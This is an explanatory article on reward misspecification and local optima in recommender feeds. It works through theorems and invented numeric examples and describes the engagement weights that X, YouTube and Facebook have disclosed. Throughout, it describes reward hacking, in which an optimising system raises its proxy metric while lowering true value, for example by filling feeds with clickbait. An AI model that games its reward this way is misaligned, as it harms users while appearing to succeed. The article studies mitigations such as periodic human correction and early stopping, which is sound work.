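# Reward misspecification and local optima in AI systems that choose actions or rankings under constraints

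## How a decision system chooses actions and rankings

An AI decision system chooses actions or rankings by searching for the option that scores highest on an objective a computer can measure. Social media feeds, news aggregators, streaming services, online shops and ad-targeting systems choose what to show in roughly this way. If the objective leaves out something people want, the highest-scoring option may be a bad one. Researchers call this *reward misspecification*. If the search stops too early, the system may settle on a *local optimum*, an option that no small change improves even though a better one exists further away.

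Reward misspecification and local optima can look identical to users, since both produce a poor feed. They need different repairs, and a repair for one can make the other worse. A more powerful search may help a system escape a local optimum, but it can do real damage if the system's objective is wrong.

### The parts of the system

The *true objective* is whatever the people a system serves, or its designers, want it to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. For a news feed it might be that readers end the week better informed and don't regret the time they spent. (Readers and designers may of course want different things, and so may the people who write the posts. The phrase "true objective" doesn't settle whose wishes count.)

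A server can't log whether a reader is better informed, so designers build the system to maximise a measurable score instead, called a *proxy reward*. On feeds, the proxy usually comes from *engagement*, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. Engagement is a sensible choice because people think it correlates with value. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) includes that belief in its definition of engagement, which is behaviour in the ordinary course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on preventing reward hacking, requires a proxy reward to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that some existing "base" policy produces. A correlation measured under one way of running a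 feed may therefore not hold under another.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action or ranking in each situation. For example, one user's feed on one morning is a single output of a policy that covers every user and every morning. The *search method* is the procedure used to look for a policy with a high proxy reward. It can be anything from training a neural network to having a team of engineers try changes and keep the ones that raise a metric. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" for a process that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward but may not reach even a local optimum. The *constraints* limit which policies are open to the search.

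A proxy almost always differs from the true objective somewhere, and many of the differences are harmless. If a proxy counted every benefit at half its worth, the same policy would still come out on top. Reward misspecification means a difference that changes which policy scores best. Skalse and colleagues apply a stricter test, which covers every pair of policies and not only the winner. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the proxy value of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its true value. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are any two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

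$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

*Reward hacking* occurs when a system switches to a policy that raises the proxy but lowers the true value. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post on the causes of bad incentives in AI, use "misgeneralisation" for a different problem, in which the feedback may have been correct but the system extrapolates it in ways nobody intended.

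### One feed request, step by step

The social network X (2026) publishes code for its "For You" feed, so readers can follow a request from start to finish. X first put this code on the software-hosting site GitHub in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and released an updated version in May.

When a user opens the app, the system fetches that user's recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, mainly from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and a similarity search over posts from the whole network. For the search, a model turns the user and each post into lists of numbers, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and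 posts that contain muted keywords.

For each surviving post, a neural network predicts how likely the user is to respond in each of fifteen ways. These include welcome responses, such as a like, reply, repost or share, and complaints, such as muting or blocking the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for complaints, and adds the results to get the post's score. It then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that no one author fills the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The system sorts the posts by final score and keeps the top few. Final checks remove deleted posts, spam, gore and multiple branches of the same conversation. The user receives a *slate*, the ordered list of items shown together.

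The details vary by platform. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* (2026) publicly describes how Instagram orders posts from followed accounts. A lightweight model picks about 700 posts, then the system scores about 500 and tries to balance the types of content. Its predictions include how likely the user is to skip a post and how likely they are to send it in a direct message. Stray and colleagues describe the same general pattern across the industry. A first pass that uses little compute narrows a pool of up to billions of items to a few hundred or few thousand, which the system scores carefully and then re-ranks by comparing them with each other. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommender models, places diversity, fairness and revenue goals in this re-ranking stage.

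The weighted score is the most concrete form of the proxy reward, and everything from the candidate sources to the final filters is part of the policy. Two searches run at very different speeds. Within each request, the system looks for the best posts among the candidates. Sorting by score is enough if a slate's value is just the sum of its posts' scores, but a lightweight model has already discarded most of the pool in the first pass, and those posts never get a careful score. Over weeks and months, training adjusts the prediction models while engineers adjust weights and rules. This slower search is over policies, and it is mainly here that the system can get stuck in a local optimum.

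### When one choice affects the next

A single request looks like a one-off choice, but today's slate can alter what the user wants, or whether they come back, tomorrow. The usual way to describe repeated choice is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state (here, roughly, the user's interests and history), it takes an action (a slate), it collects a reward, and the action influences the state that follows. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected total

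$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Repeated choices also let the system learn. *Exploration* means trying options that do not currently look best to find out how good they are. A feed records clicks only on posts it showed, so a system that never explores can underrate a kind of post indefinitely because it has collected no evidence about it.

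### Two questions and three feeds

Telling the two failures apart requires checking separately whether the policy that scores best on the proxy is a good policy and whether the search found that policy.

| | The search found the proxy's best policy | The search stopped short of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The proxy's best policy is good** | The system works as intended | A local optimum, or an unfinished search, costs people value; a better search helps |
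| **The proxy's best policy is bad** | The system does harm by succeeding at its task | The result depends on where the search stopped; a better search may help or hurt |

An invented example shows why the bottom right cell is awkward. Suppose a feed has ten slots and, for simplicity, treat each possible feed as a whole policy. Feed A, the current one, contains only recent posts from accounts the user follows, and has a proxy score of 5 and a true value of 6. Feed C replaces four of those posts with varied, useful posts from elsewhere, and has a proxy score of 7 and a true value of 9. Feed B contains ten clickbait posts, and has a proxy score of 9, the highest of any feed, but a true value of 2.

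Suppose every small change to A lowers the proxy. Users skip a lone gardening article among posts from friends, so the slot loses the click it used to get. They start to see the feed as a place to discover things only when it has several such posts. A weak search that swaps one post at a time will try A's neighbours, find that they all score below 5, and stay at A. A search that can swap up to four posts at once reaches C. Suppose it stops there because no feed within four swaps of C scores higher on the proxy. A search that can replace the whole slate finds B.

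| Search | Where it ends | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap at a time | Feed A | 5 | 6 |
| Up to four swaps at once | Feed C | 7 | 9 |
| The whole slate at once | Feed B | 9 | 2 |

Engineers who watch only the proxy will see two successful upgrades, even though only the first helped users and the second made their feed much worse. C, by far the best feed for users, is in the same problematic cell as A. Users got C only because the search was too weak to find the clickbait.

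Neither question is easy to answer in a real system. Finding one better-scoring policy is enough to show that the search missed the best one, but confirming that it found the best one requires a mathematical proof or a check of every alternative. It is also hard to tell whether the proxy's best policy is good, because people often have to judge a policy that nobody has yet seen run, and the proxy can't help them.

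The jump from C to B is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states more precisely that optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and that how much this matters depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. The proxy and the true value rise together between A and C, so anyone who had studied only those two feeds would have thought the proxy was good.

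### Three kinds of constraint

An *imposed requirement* is a limit that designers add on purpose, such as a cap on the share of harmful items. Other examples are X's filters for spam and gore, and the numeric "guardrails" that Stray and colleagues describe, which limit how much later product changes may reduce, say, a news feed's diversity. Requirements can block exploits. If a rule allows at most two clickbait posts per slate, feed B is excluded, C becomes the proxy's best feed, and a stronger search becomes safe, as long as the system recognises clickbait and no other bad feed outscores C. The effect depends heavily on how designers write the rule. Reserving eight of the ten slots for followed accounts excludes C as well as B, which leaves the user with A.

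A *policy restriction* is a limit on what the policy can observe or represent. For example, X's ranking model scores each post without seeing the other candidates, which X calls candidate isolation. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch, so the system can store and reuse it. But the model cannot represent a judgement like "show this explainer unless the feed already has one". The later step that marks down repeated authors partly makes up for this, but it only addresses repetition by author.

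Restrictions can also create local optima. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, discuss this for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that most increases expected reward. These methods converge to the best policy when the policy is unrestricted and the starting states are varied enough, but they can get stuck at poor policies when it is restricted. This is roughly because a policy that can't distinguish two situations has to change its behaviour in both at once. A change that would increase reward if made completely can then reduce reward if made only slightly, so a search that proceeds by small steps never reaches the better policy.

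A *resource limit* is an unavoidable scarcity of something the system uses, such as screen slots, user attention or budget. Its main effect is to force trade-offs, which make small faults in a proxy start to matter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot. The true values of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, while the proxy value is 1 for each room. With unlimited time, the robot cleans all three rooms, so the proxy's errors do no harm. If we add a time limit to their example, so that the robot can clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, the attic and bedroom have a proxy value of 2 and the kitchen has 1, although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

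Feeds always operate under finite attention and screen space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The limits on attention and space cap these four goals jointly, so once the system reaches the cap, it can increase one only by reducing another.

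## Why maximising an incomplete measure can end by lowering true value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build a general model of these trade-offs and work out when optimising a proxy that omits some of people's goals leaves them worse off than not optimising at all. In their model, this can happen even if the proxy is right about everything it includes.

### More goals than the proxy includes

The model describes the state of the world by $L$ *attributes*, numbers that measure things people care about. The true value $U$ goes up whenever any attribute goes up. The designers can't list everything, so their proxy depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it goes up with each of those.

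A resource limit makes some states impossible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write this limit as $C(s) \le 0$, where $s$ is the state and $C$ increases with each attribute, so more of any attribute uses more of the resource. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system begins at some state, moves step by step through possible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as the limit allows. Because the system always reaches this maximum, the model has no local optima, and any harm comes from misspecification alone.

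Their Theorem 1 is that if the system settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. For the proof, suppose a feed has settled while content diversity, which its proxy omits, is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the resource for ad revenue, which the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the feed hadn't reached the proxy's maximum and couldn't have settled there. The same argument applies at any level of diversity above the floor, so the feed can settle only when diversity is at the floor.

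This doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be suboptimal, since an attribute's minimum value can be tolerable.

### The recommender, with numbers

In their recommender example, the attributes are ad revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$). True value is the sum $A+B+C+D$. The resource limit requires the squares of the four numbers to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use $A+B$ as the proxy.

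Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine the feed starting out chronological or random, with high diversity and well-being. The table shows one simple route from an invented starting point of that kind.

| State $(A, B, C, D)$ | Proxy $A+B$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

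The proxy rises throughout, but true value rises to 20, the highest the limit allows, and then falls below where it started. The fall also gets steeper. The last step in the table raises the proxy by about 0.14 and lowers true value by about 1.86, so a team that pursues the final one per cent of its metric does the most damage per unit of proxy gained.

*Sensitivity* explains the turn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

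$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much true value one more unit of the resource buys when it goes to that attribute. In the recommender example this works out as $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, revenue and quality have a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity and well-being only 0.07, so moving resources towards the proxy's attributes is a very good trade. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1 and there is nothing to gain from moving anything. After that the same trade destroys value. As diversity approaches zero its sensitivity grows without limit, which is why the last step costs so much.

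So a proxy can be a good guide at one point and a bad one later, even though neither the proxy nor people's wishes have changed, because the amount of each thing the feed already provides is different.

### When the loss has no limit

True value in this example falls no lower than 14.1, which is only modestly worse than 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as a case of their main result, Theorem 2, which concerns losses of any size, but it fits the theorem only loosely. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some of the resource. In this example, resource use depends on the attribute's square, so lowering the attribute frees resource only while it is above zero. Lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use up resource, so diversity is 0 at the proxy's maximum.

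Theorem 2 has two conditions. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level $u$, the possible states with true value of at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and doesn't stretch to infinity. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, for any level of true value, however terrible, maximising the proxy leaves true value at or below that level if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This is true whichever incomplete proxy the designers chose and whatever search method the system uses.

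The first condition fails if, for example, the only limit is that the four attributes add up to at most 20. The feed could then trade diversity for revenue one for one indefinitely, and true value would stay at 20. True value can fall without limit only if the trades get worse as they go on, either because people care less about each extra unit of revenue or because each extra unit requires giving up more of the other attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that whenever the first condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy and a route along which true value keeps returning to some fixed level.

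The recommender's loss becomes unbounded if diversity and well-being have no floor and each point below zero frees one more unit of the resource. Negative values make sense here because a feed can surely leave a community worse off than no feed would. With diversity and well-being both at −50, revenue and quality have 200 units to share and reach 10 each, so the proxy is 20 and true value is −80. With both at −150, the proxy rises to about 28 and true value falls to about −272.

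Whether a real feed behaves like this depends on whether further harm keeps raising engagement. A feed with no variety left can't get more clicks by reducing variety. Well-being might fall a long way, but the theorem also requires each further fall to free up something that raises engagement, and nothing in the model shows that it would. The bounded version is probably the better guide for ordinary feeds.

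### Three repairs, and what each assumes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three changes to the set-up avoid the loss. The proofs add some smoothness assumptions, and they assume that returns diminish as attributes grow.

Suppose the system could optimise the proxy without changing diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits. If the proxy also weighs its own attributes as people do, every gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true value, because nothing else changes. In the recommender, this prevents harm but also prevents any improvement from (1, 1, 7, 7), where diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units and the remaining 2 allow nothing better than $A = B = 1$. In practice, it is also hard to see how a system could avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed.

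A person can update the proxy regularly by checking the state at fixed intervals and either supplying a new proxy or switching the system off. Without further assumptions, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee, since between two checks the system might severely reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny proxy gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces omitted attributes only as much as proxy gains require. They show that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small proxy gains are also true gains. The system must move slowly enough between checks that the person can revise the proxy before it goes too far.

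At (1, 1, 7, 7) the most sensitive attributes are revenue and quality, so $A+B$ is the right proxy. It stays right until (5, 5, 5, 5), where the person should switch the system off. Switching it off at that point is the only repair needed along this route.

The guarantee can also stop applying before true value reaches its maximum. In the state (1, 1, 1, 9.85), which has a true value of 12.85, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, but the proxy has room for only two. Whichever two the person picks, the system may increase them by reducing the third, which matters just as much. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a safe proxy here, even though a true value of 20 is possible.

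The two repairs can be combined. At each check, the person puts only the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the system freezes everything else. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 9.85), the system trades well-being against revenue until both are 7 (true value 16), then revenue against quality until both are 5 (true value 18), and finally well-being against diversity, ending at (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the combination always converges to the best possible state. But it needs the assumptions of both repairs, and someone must know at each check which attribute matters most and which matters least. One of those may be community well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't measure it. People must also keep the power to change the proxy.

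Regular updating is the repair closest to what engineers already do by hand, which is to write a reward, watch what the system does and patch the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates this loop. In one of its examples, a traffic controller whose proxy reward is average speed may learn to make cars block the on-ramps to a highway. The method trains a policy on the current reward, then shows a person pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, such as an older system. It learns a correction to the reward from the person's choices, and repeats. Where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries to leave it unchanged. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the bad run's score, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from scores that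 are too high.

On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, and it needed far fewer choices between runs than learning a reward from scratch. But a formula generated those choices, so the experiments show only that the correction works when the judge can tell which run was better, which is the hard part for something like well-being.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

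One response to Theorem 2 is to include every attribute in the proxy, even roughly. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth made the related objection in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes, when a proxy might instead respond to every attribute and be simpler than what people want.

In the recommender example, including diversity and well-being in the proxy helps a lot, even if their weights are only roughly right. If the proxy gives revenue and quality twice the weight of the other two, its maximum is near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), where true value is 19, only 1 below the best possible. If it gives revenue and quality a hundred times the weight, true value ends at 14.3, which is almost as bad as leaving the other two out.

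Cross and colleagues show that including every attribute in a proxy does not, in general, stop optimisation from lowering true value. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising it ever more powerfully always drives true value to its lowest possible level, and they find conditions under which some catastrophic proxy depends on every attribute. They also study a world with finitely many states, in which training guarantees that the system's values differ from people's in at most a given fraction of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee whenever it allows disagreement about even one state.

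In one example, a railway junction has two switches and so four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is right about three quarters of the states, yet a powerful optimiser maximising it will crash the trains. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so the share of states a trainer can safely get wrong quickly becomes tiny. The problem is less severe if people regard many states as perfect.

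These results show that a terrible proxy can pass the test, but not that training tends to produce one. It would take bad luck for a proxy's only error to fall in exactly the worst place.

### How rarely a proxy is safe everywhere

Skalse and colleagues ask whether any improvement on the proxy could lower true value, regardless of what the optimiser will actually do. They call the proxy and the true reward an *unhackable* pair if the two never rank two available policies in opposite orders. Raising the proxy can then never lower true value.

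Some incomplete proxies pass this test. If cleaning each of the household robot's three rooms is instead worth 1, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the rooms it counts, and at worst skips the kitchen in exchange, which leaves true value unchanged. A proxy that counts only the attic fails, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. In this example, omission is harmless as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy counts.

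This safety disappears if the robot can choose how often to clean each room. Cleaning the attic half the time and never the kitchen scores 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and always the kitchen scores 0.4 on that proxy but 1.4 on the true reward. The two rewards are now hackable because the policy with the higher proxy score has the lower true value.

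Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies with "volume", meaning that it contains some policy and every small adjustment to it. On such a set, a proxy is hackable unless it is *equivalent* to the true reward or one of the two is *trivial*. Equivalent rewards rank all the policies identically, while a trivial reward gives every policy the same value and so is useless as a proxy.

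The proof uses a policy's *visit counts*, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the matching reward, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in visit counts raises value under one and lowers it under the other. That change is possible when the set of allowed policies has volume in this space. It is still possible when only policies that already score well on the proxy are allowed, because that set has volume too.

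Skalse and colleagues prove that when only finitely many policies are available, as when a team must choose between six finished versions of a ranker, every true reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to systems that have the right reward but plan with a faulty model of how the world responds, such as a recommender that trains on simulated users. For those systems, a finite set of policies doesn't provide the same guarantee.

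Critics usually complain that this definition is far too strict, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks one pair of policies among billions, even if no search would ever visit either policy. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a huge true value, such as their example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Nobody needs to guard against that possibility. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

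*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking more loosely, as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true value than the base policy people started from. In the recommender example, moving from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) raises the proxy but lowers true value from 20 to about 19.5, so the pair of rewards is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under the looser definition, no hacking has occurred, because 19.5 is well above the starting value of 16. The looser definition is closer to what a platform would want to know before launching a new ranker, though a team using it could lose most of its gains without noticing. Theorem 1 is most useful as a reason not to look for a proxy that is safe under unlimited optimisation, but it doesn't establish how often optimisation goes wrong.

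### Why true value rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, try to explain why true reward can rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised in a Markov decision process. They describe each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward are two directions through it. The angle between them measures how misspecified the proxy is. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank every policy the same way.

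Suppose training starts inside the shape and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, true value also rises at first. When the path reaches a face, it slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may point away from the true reward, in which case true value starts to fall.

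A feed with two kinds of post shows how maximising an incomplete measure can lower true value. A user has six minutes to spend on clickbait posts, which take one minute each, and useful articles, which take two. The proxy is the number of clicks, one per post of either kind, and the true value is the number of useful articles read.

| Clickbait posts | Useful articles | Minutes used | Proxy (clicks) | True value |
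|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

While the user has time left, adding articles and clickbait posts equally gains clicks fastest, and everyone benefits. Once the six minutes are full, the only way to gain clicks is to replace each article with two clickbait posts. The proxy's error was the same throughout, but it did no harm until the feed reached the time limit.

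Karwowski and colleagues show that true value can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the feed example these angles are 45 and about 18 degrees, and true value does fall. A more accurate proxy makes a smaller angle with the true reward, so its path is less likely to meet a face that turns it the wrong way. More optimisation makes a fall more likely because each time the path hits another face, it turns again and the proxy rises more slowly.

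One study tested how often true value falls as a proxy is optimised harder, using small artificial problems: grids, a grid with a cliff edge, branching trees and randomly generated environments. For each one, the researchers drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to get ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength and checked whether true value rose and then dropped. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments, out of 30,400 data points.

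That figure shows that the effect can occur without a strange environment or a carefully chosen bad proxy. It isn't an estimate of how often real feeds go wrong, because platforms don't choose their proxies at random, and the count includes drops of any size and depends on how many of the ten proxies closely matched true value.

### Stopping early, and what it costs

If true value rises and then falls, the natural remedy is to stop in time. The difficulty is that nobody can see the true value. Karwowski and colleagues get around this by watching how quickly the proxy rises. Suppose designers are confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Write $\pi_i$ for the policy after step $i$, $\eta_i$ for its visit counts, $J_1$ for proxy value and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ for the length of the proxy's direction within the shape. Training should stop at the first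 step where

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour. When it drops below the right side, further training would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle $\theta$.

In the feed example, the visit counts are the numbers of posts. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance at first and 0.45 once the user's time runs out. With $\theta$ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 1. The second rate is below it, so training stops at two posts of each kind, where the true value is 2. Unlimited training would have ended at a true value of 0.

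The rule is deliberately pessimistic, so it can stop too early. Suppose users value the short posts and find the long articles tedious. The angle is still 45 degrees, so the rule still stops at two of each, and users get a value of 2 when they could have had 6. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In the randomly generated environments, the typical loss was almost nothing, and a minority of bad cases produced most of the 10% average. On the cliff grids, the typical loss was over 40%.

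The rule also depends heavily on $\theta$. If the feed's designers had believed their proxy was within 10 degrees of the true reward, the threshold would have been about 0.25 and training would have continued to six clickbait posts. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that when $\theta$ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. They suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgements of the true reward, where those are available. Visit counts are also hard to measure in a large system, because estimating them means running the policy many times, which may take a lot of resources and still gives a noisy result.

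They also derive a score that includes this pessimism, so maximising it gives the best result under the worst true reward within $\theta$. Over the full shape of visit counts, every local optimum of this score is also global, so a search that can move freely through the shape can't get stuck. A restricted policy of the kind discussed in the previous section still might.

Much more capable systems may need some limit on optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that score only outcomes. It notes that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. But it also gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is harmless while a sufficiently capable system does catastrophic damage, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information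 about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Finding that amount, like finding $\theta$, is hard because it requires knowing how far the proxy is from the true objective.

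## Ranking by predicted engagement and what it leaves out

Large social media feeds mostly order posts as X does, by a weighted sum of predicted responses. If a model gives a probability $p_k$ that the user will respond to a post in way $k$, and that response has a weight of $w_k$, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't determine the weights, so someone at the company has to decide how many likes a reply is worth.

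### How one weight reverses a feed

Suppose a feed scores three candidate posts on likes and replies only. The probabilities below are invented. A like has a weight of 1, and the last two columns compare two possible weights for a reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 1 | Score with reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
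| A guide to pruning roses | 20% | 4% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 10% | 8% | 0.18 | 0.90 |

With a reply weight of 1, the photo ranks first and the insult last. A weight of 10 exactly reverses the order, even though the user's tastes and the model's predictions haven't changed. Those predictions could be perfectly accurate, so a better model wouldn't settle which order is right.

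### Four ways to get the score wrong

The score can be wrong because it omits an attribute, gives one the wrong weight, relies on a biased measurement, or uses the wrong time horizon. These errors need different repairs.

The rose guide might contain bad advice that kills the roses. If none of the predicted responses depends on whether a guide is accurate, accuracy is a missing attribute, and changing the weights can't make the score account for it. This is the kind of error that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model. Fixing it requires new information, such as ratings from gardeners.

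A wrong weight is easier to fix. If users enjoy conversations roughly as much as liking things, a reply weight of 10 is too high, and an engineer can lower it.

Biased measurement is harder to spot because it can look like a wrong weight. Suppose a welcome reply really is worth ten likes, but seven out of eight replies to the insult come from people who wish they hadn't seen it. The insult then has a 1% chance of a welcome reply, not 8%, and its score should be 0.20. The right order is the guide, the photo, the insult. No reply weight produces this order from the recorded replies, because putting the guide above the photo requires a weight above 5 and putting the photo above the insult requires a weight below 3.3. The designers need a way to tell welcome replies from unwelcome ones.

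The score can also use the wrong time horizon. The insult might keep someone on the app for five more minutes tonight but make them less likely to open it next week. A score built from tonight's responses leaves out that later effect, even if it measures those responses perfectly. In a Markov decision process, using such a score amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero.

### What platforms have disclosed

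X's published code gives the most detailed public example of these weights. X says it has removed every hand-engineered input from the system, but the weights are still constants in a settings file. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of the updated code, counts about sixty predictions per post, compared with fifteen in X's own overview. By its account, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20, and each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. If the user and the author follow each other, the reply weight for an original post rises to 20, which favours friends' posts that the user is likely to answer.

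Reporting a post has a weight of −234, and liking it has a weight of 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the probability that this particular user will report the post, and doesn't count reports from other people. Many people were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect.

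X's weights would rank the insult first of the three invented posts, with a score of 0.45, followed by the guide at 0.30 and the photo at 0.25. But if the model also predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would report the insult, the insult's score would fall to about 0.22 and it would rank last. A tiny error in predicting a rare response can therefore affect the ranking as much as a large error in predicting a common one.

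The weights have changed over time. X, then called Twitter, first published ranking code in March 2023. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a like was then worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. A reply is now worth ten likes, though the comparison is rough because the two formulas combine different sets of predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* notes that platforms change such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since the release.

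In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching over videos that they merely clicked on. Three of its engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, explained in a 2016 paper that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. A click mostly shows that the title and thumbnail attracted the viewer. Ranking by watch time removes that bias by giving little weight to views that end after ten seconds, but it still counts an hour that someone regrets the same as an hour they were glad to spend.

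Facebook's best-known change to its ranking weights came in January 2018, when it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. The details became public in 2021, when the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. Based on these documents, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a substantial comment for thirty. The *Washington Post* reported that the angry emoji had counted for as much as the loving one, although Facebook's own data scientists found in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero in 2020, but angry comments could still earn points.

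### When a long visit is a bad sign

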